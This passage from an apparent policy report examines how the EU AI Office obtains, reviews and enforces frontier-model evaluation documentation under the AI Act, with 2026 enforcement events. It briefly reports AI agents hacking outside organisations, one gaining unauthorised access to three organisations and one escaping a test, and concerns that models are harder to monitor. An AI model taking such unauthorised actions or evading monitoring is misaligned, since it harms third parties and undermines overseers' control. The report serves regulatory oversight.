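A better study would score a set of files for completeness and have independent teams rerun a random selection of the tests with strong elicitation. If keeping detailed records makes providers test more carefully, the gap between the reported score and the new one should be smaller for more complete files. If completeness mainly reflects good writing, the gap should be about as large for complete files as for sparse ones. The study would need about 29 files to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Few providers have systemic-risk duties, so most would have to contribute several models, and files from one company are not fully independent of each other.

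Changes over time would also help show how well the documentation reflects the quality of an assessment. Fines should lead to more testing as well as longer descriptions of it, so outside testers should get more time, external tests should finish before broad internal use, and uplift trials should resume. Companies could still exaggerate these changes, but outside testers can confirm the dates and the access they had. If the documentation grows longer over the next two years without these changes, the sceptics will have the stronger case.

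## How the AI Office obtains and checks the documentation

Since August 2026 the AI Office has had formal powers to demand providers' documentation, test their models, order changes and fine providers. It doesn't have to use these powers in a fixed order, although some depend on others.

### Asking for the file

The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", a conversation with the provider before any formal demand. The formal step is a request for information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can request the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must:

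- state its legal basis and purpose;
- specify the information required;
- set a period for the answer;
- indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Commission needs little justification to ask for the Section 2 documentation, because the provider must already keep it. The annex does not list transcripts, run logs or contracts with outside testers, so the Commission has to request them as additional information and be able to show that it needs them. A provider could reasonably object to handing over every transcript if a random sample would be enough.

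Lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for the answer. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently ignores a request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, and for a company with a turnover of €20 billion it is €600 million.

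The Commission can fine a provider for giving a misleading answer to a formal request, even if the provider has not breached its testing duties. It could therefore fine a provider that tested its model well but described the tests carelessly, for instance by copying the settings from an older model's file. Article 101 does not expressly provide for fines for misleading answers in a structured dialogue, so a provider has a stronger reason to check its answers when the same questions are repeated in a formal request.

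The AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The title could mislead providers because, for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, companies do not have to answer a simple request. Only a request issued by decision is stricter, according to Mondaq. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. It requires the provider to supply the information, so treating a "simple" request about a model as optional would be risky.

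### Reviewing the answers and testing the model

The Act sets no method or deadline for reviewing the answers. A sensible first check is to compare the file with the Model Report and anything the company has published, looking for differences in dates, model versions and numbers of runs. The AI Office can do this without access to the model.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The AI Office may do this to assess compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also do it to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, without having to show that an earlier request failed.

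The Act does not define "insufficient". A complete answer is sufficient if it settles the question, even if it describes weak tests. Model M's file, for example, shows that nobody attacked the chat app with memory switched on, but it can't show whether such an attack would succeed. If the provider's compliance depends on that, the file is insufficient even if it is complete, and the AI Office has grounds to test the model.

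The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how such an evaluation works. It has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's decision must specify the means, conditions and time limit for access, which has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. Access may include:

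- an API;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require it to switch off logging where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. With logging on, the provider could read the test questions and train its next model on them. This access is much wider than most outside testers have had, and it would let officials repeat a provider's test with fine-tuning or without filters.

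The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It has to consider whether they share ownership, management or staff with a provider, and any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It may choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel, and the provider can object if it gives reasons. Recent contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule may still cause difficulty because the field is small, and many of the people who know how to test the most capable models have recently worked for the companies that make them.

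### Corrective measures and fines

After reviewing a file or testing a model, the Commission can request changes under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text. It can ask the provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at Union level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

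The first of these covers the documentation duty in Article 53 but not the testing duty in Article 55. The Commission therefore has a clear power to ask a provider to complete its documentation, but no equally clear power to request better tests. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) supports a wider reading, since it describes requests for measures as a way to enforce the obligations in general. A provider could answer that a recital can't add an article to a list that leaves it out. The Commission can avoid this dispute by negotiating. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a structured dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding.

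The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching the relevant provisions of the Act, including Article 55, or for refusing access to a model. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made in a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

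In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears, on first examination, to have broken the Act.

The time limits for fines also affect how long a provider should keep its test records. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, for example because a required entry is still missing, the five years begin only when the breach ends. A request for documents restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. A provider that deleted its records after five years might therefore lack the evidence to defend itself.

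### Confidentiality and outside scrutiny

*Article 78*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. This covers trade secrets, intellectual property, source code and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their task. They must store it securely and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

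Outside researchers therefore can't check whether the AI Office read a file carefully or reached a sound conclusion about it. They may learn that the Commission has fined a company but not see the test results that led to the fine. Some of this secrecy protects safeguards that are still in use, but there is much less reason to keep general findings secret. The AI Office could probably publish how many providers used outside testers, or how long the testers had, without revealing any company's secrets.

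The duty to delete data may also weaken supervision, because the AI Office can compare a new model's file with the previous model's only if it still has the older one. It could argue that it needs to keep old files for this purpose, or ask the provider for the older file again. A signatory to the Code should still have that file, because the Code's retention period is ten years.

Article 78's confidentiality rules leave authorities free to issue warnings and allow the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the Union under an agreement that protects it adequately. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read unredacted documents on the Commission's file, although the Commission may withhold some in exceptional cases. People who volunteer documents are taken to agree to this access, so the provider's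 lawyers may see a critical report that an outside evaluator sends to the AI Office.

### The first requests, August to December 2026

Mondaq says the AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August 2026, while Mätzler says 24 August. For at least some of the requests, 24 August is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

| Request | Recipients | Subject | Evaluation evidence | Answers |
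|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late August, safety | Providers of the most advanced models | Security, independent external evaluation, monitoring after release | Yes, on outside testing | All received by 9 November; contents not public |
| Late August, transparency | More than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content | Copyright and training data | No | Not public |
| 6 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Incidents and the companies' response to them | Partly, through changes to risk assessment | Not public by early December |

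Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission hasn't published the questions, so it is unclear whether it asked for complete Section 2 files or only for explanations of the testing. In September, a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment, citing the German news site Heise.

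On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The incidents were the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays Euronews' account that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not independently verified the report.

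These were probably the August requests, not a new set. On 9 November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, told Portuguese journalists about only two rounds of safety questions. In the first, the Commission asked all the main AI companies about their security, use of outside experts and monitoring of models on the market. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports her saying that all of them had replied and that the Commission was analysing the answers.

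Virkkunen also said that the Act requires companies to have outside experts test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. That goes further than the Act itself, since Annex XI allows "internal and/or external" testing and the clear requirement for outside evaluators, with its exemptions, is in the Code. The Commission could argue that testing can't reflect the state of the art under Article 55 unless outsiders take part. A provider that hasn't signed the Code would have a serious argument against that, and the first requests may show whether the Commission intends to insist on outside testing.

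The Commission sent the second round to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. It asked how many incidents had happened, which occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed afterwards. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had incomplete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, fining them for incomplete answers would not produce the missing information, and the Commission would also have to ask how they look for incidents.

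A Commission spokesperson later said that the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessment, and that it had asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites the news site Rapporteur for this. Both subjects are relevant to the quality of evaluations, the second because most checks for evaluation awareness depend on reading the model's reasoning.

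Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing before release. Those who think it does not rely on the research exception in the definition of a general-purpose AI model. But Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), limits the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work and preserves the duty to comply once a model is on the market. The exception would also be hard to apply to a model that was already on sale when it escaped a test. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack.

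Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations may follow. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had begun an evaluation under Article 92, opened proceedings or fined a model provider.

### Whether the AI Office can check what it receives

Stan puts the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people. The laboratory test in Model M's file took four people 23 business days, or 92 person-days. If each of the 36 works 220 days a year, the unit has 7,920 person-days, enough for about 86 such tests if it does nothing else. Ten models with 20 tests each would have 200 tests, so the unit could rerun fewer than half of them, even with no other work. It should choose the tests on which a provider's case for release depends. Repeating an existing test should take less time than designing one.

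The AI Office can also get help from a scientific panel. Verdict reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Lead Scientific Adviser. The members are outside experts, so they can't replace 60 more staff, but the panel can prompt requests for information, raise alerts and supply evaluators. The AI Office also has a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, and the latter may be the best source on tests that a company ran and left out of its file, since employees would know about them.

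In spring 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. By May it had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber capabilities, but had not obtained access, although the UK AI Security Institute had already tested the model. OpenAI offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* adds that a Commission spokesperson avoided answering whether the Commission had formally asked for access to Mythos.

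The Commission can now fine a provider that refuses. That power might not have resolved the Mythos case, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected partners, and it is uncertain whether that counts as placing it on the Union market. The Commission also needs a safe place to run such models. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, but it has given no details. An environment that holds a model's weights should be at least as hard to break into as the provider's own. It also has to contain the model, or an official evaluation could repeat the Hugging Face incident.

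Others want the EU to go further. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and call for the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power. Hungary has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies' laboratories, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report of 1 December. Evaluators present during the tests could see abandoned runs and last-minute changes that a later request might miss. They would need protection from company pressure, and the Act does not currently require providers to admit them.

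### Questions for Model M's provider

With so few staff, the AI Office would do best to ask Model M's provider for specific records that could change its conclusion:

- Who approved the release of M-16 after the laboratory test had reached the alarm level, on what date, and which results did they have? Please send the record of the decision.
- What happened when testers attacked M-16 with memory on, including attacks spread over several days? If nobody has tried, when did you switch memory off in the chat app?
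- How many of the 150 further attempts to repeat finding A-3 succeeded, and how did their wording differ from the examples used in training?
- What does M-16 score on the 200 laboratory questions with its refusals reduced? If you haven't run this test, why is a two-point difference on a general science test enough to connect M-16 with M-14?
- Who employed the four people who ran the laboratory test, and to whom did they report?
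- Please list every run of the laboratory test and the red-team exercise by number, including partial and abandoned runs, with the computing bills for the same period.
- Which tests did you run for cyber-attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and what were the results?
- What do your monitoring records show about the 690 API customers who didn't answer your survey?
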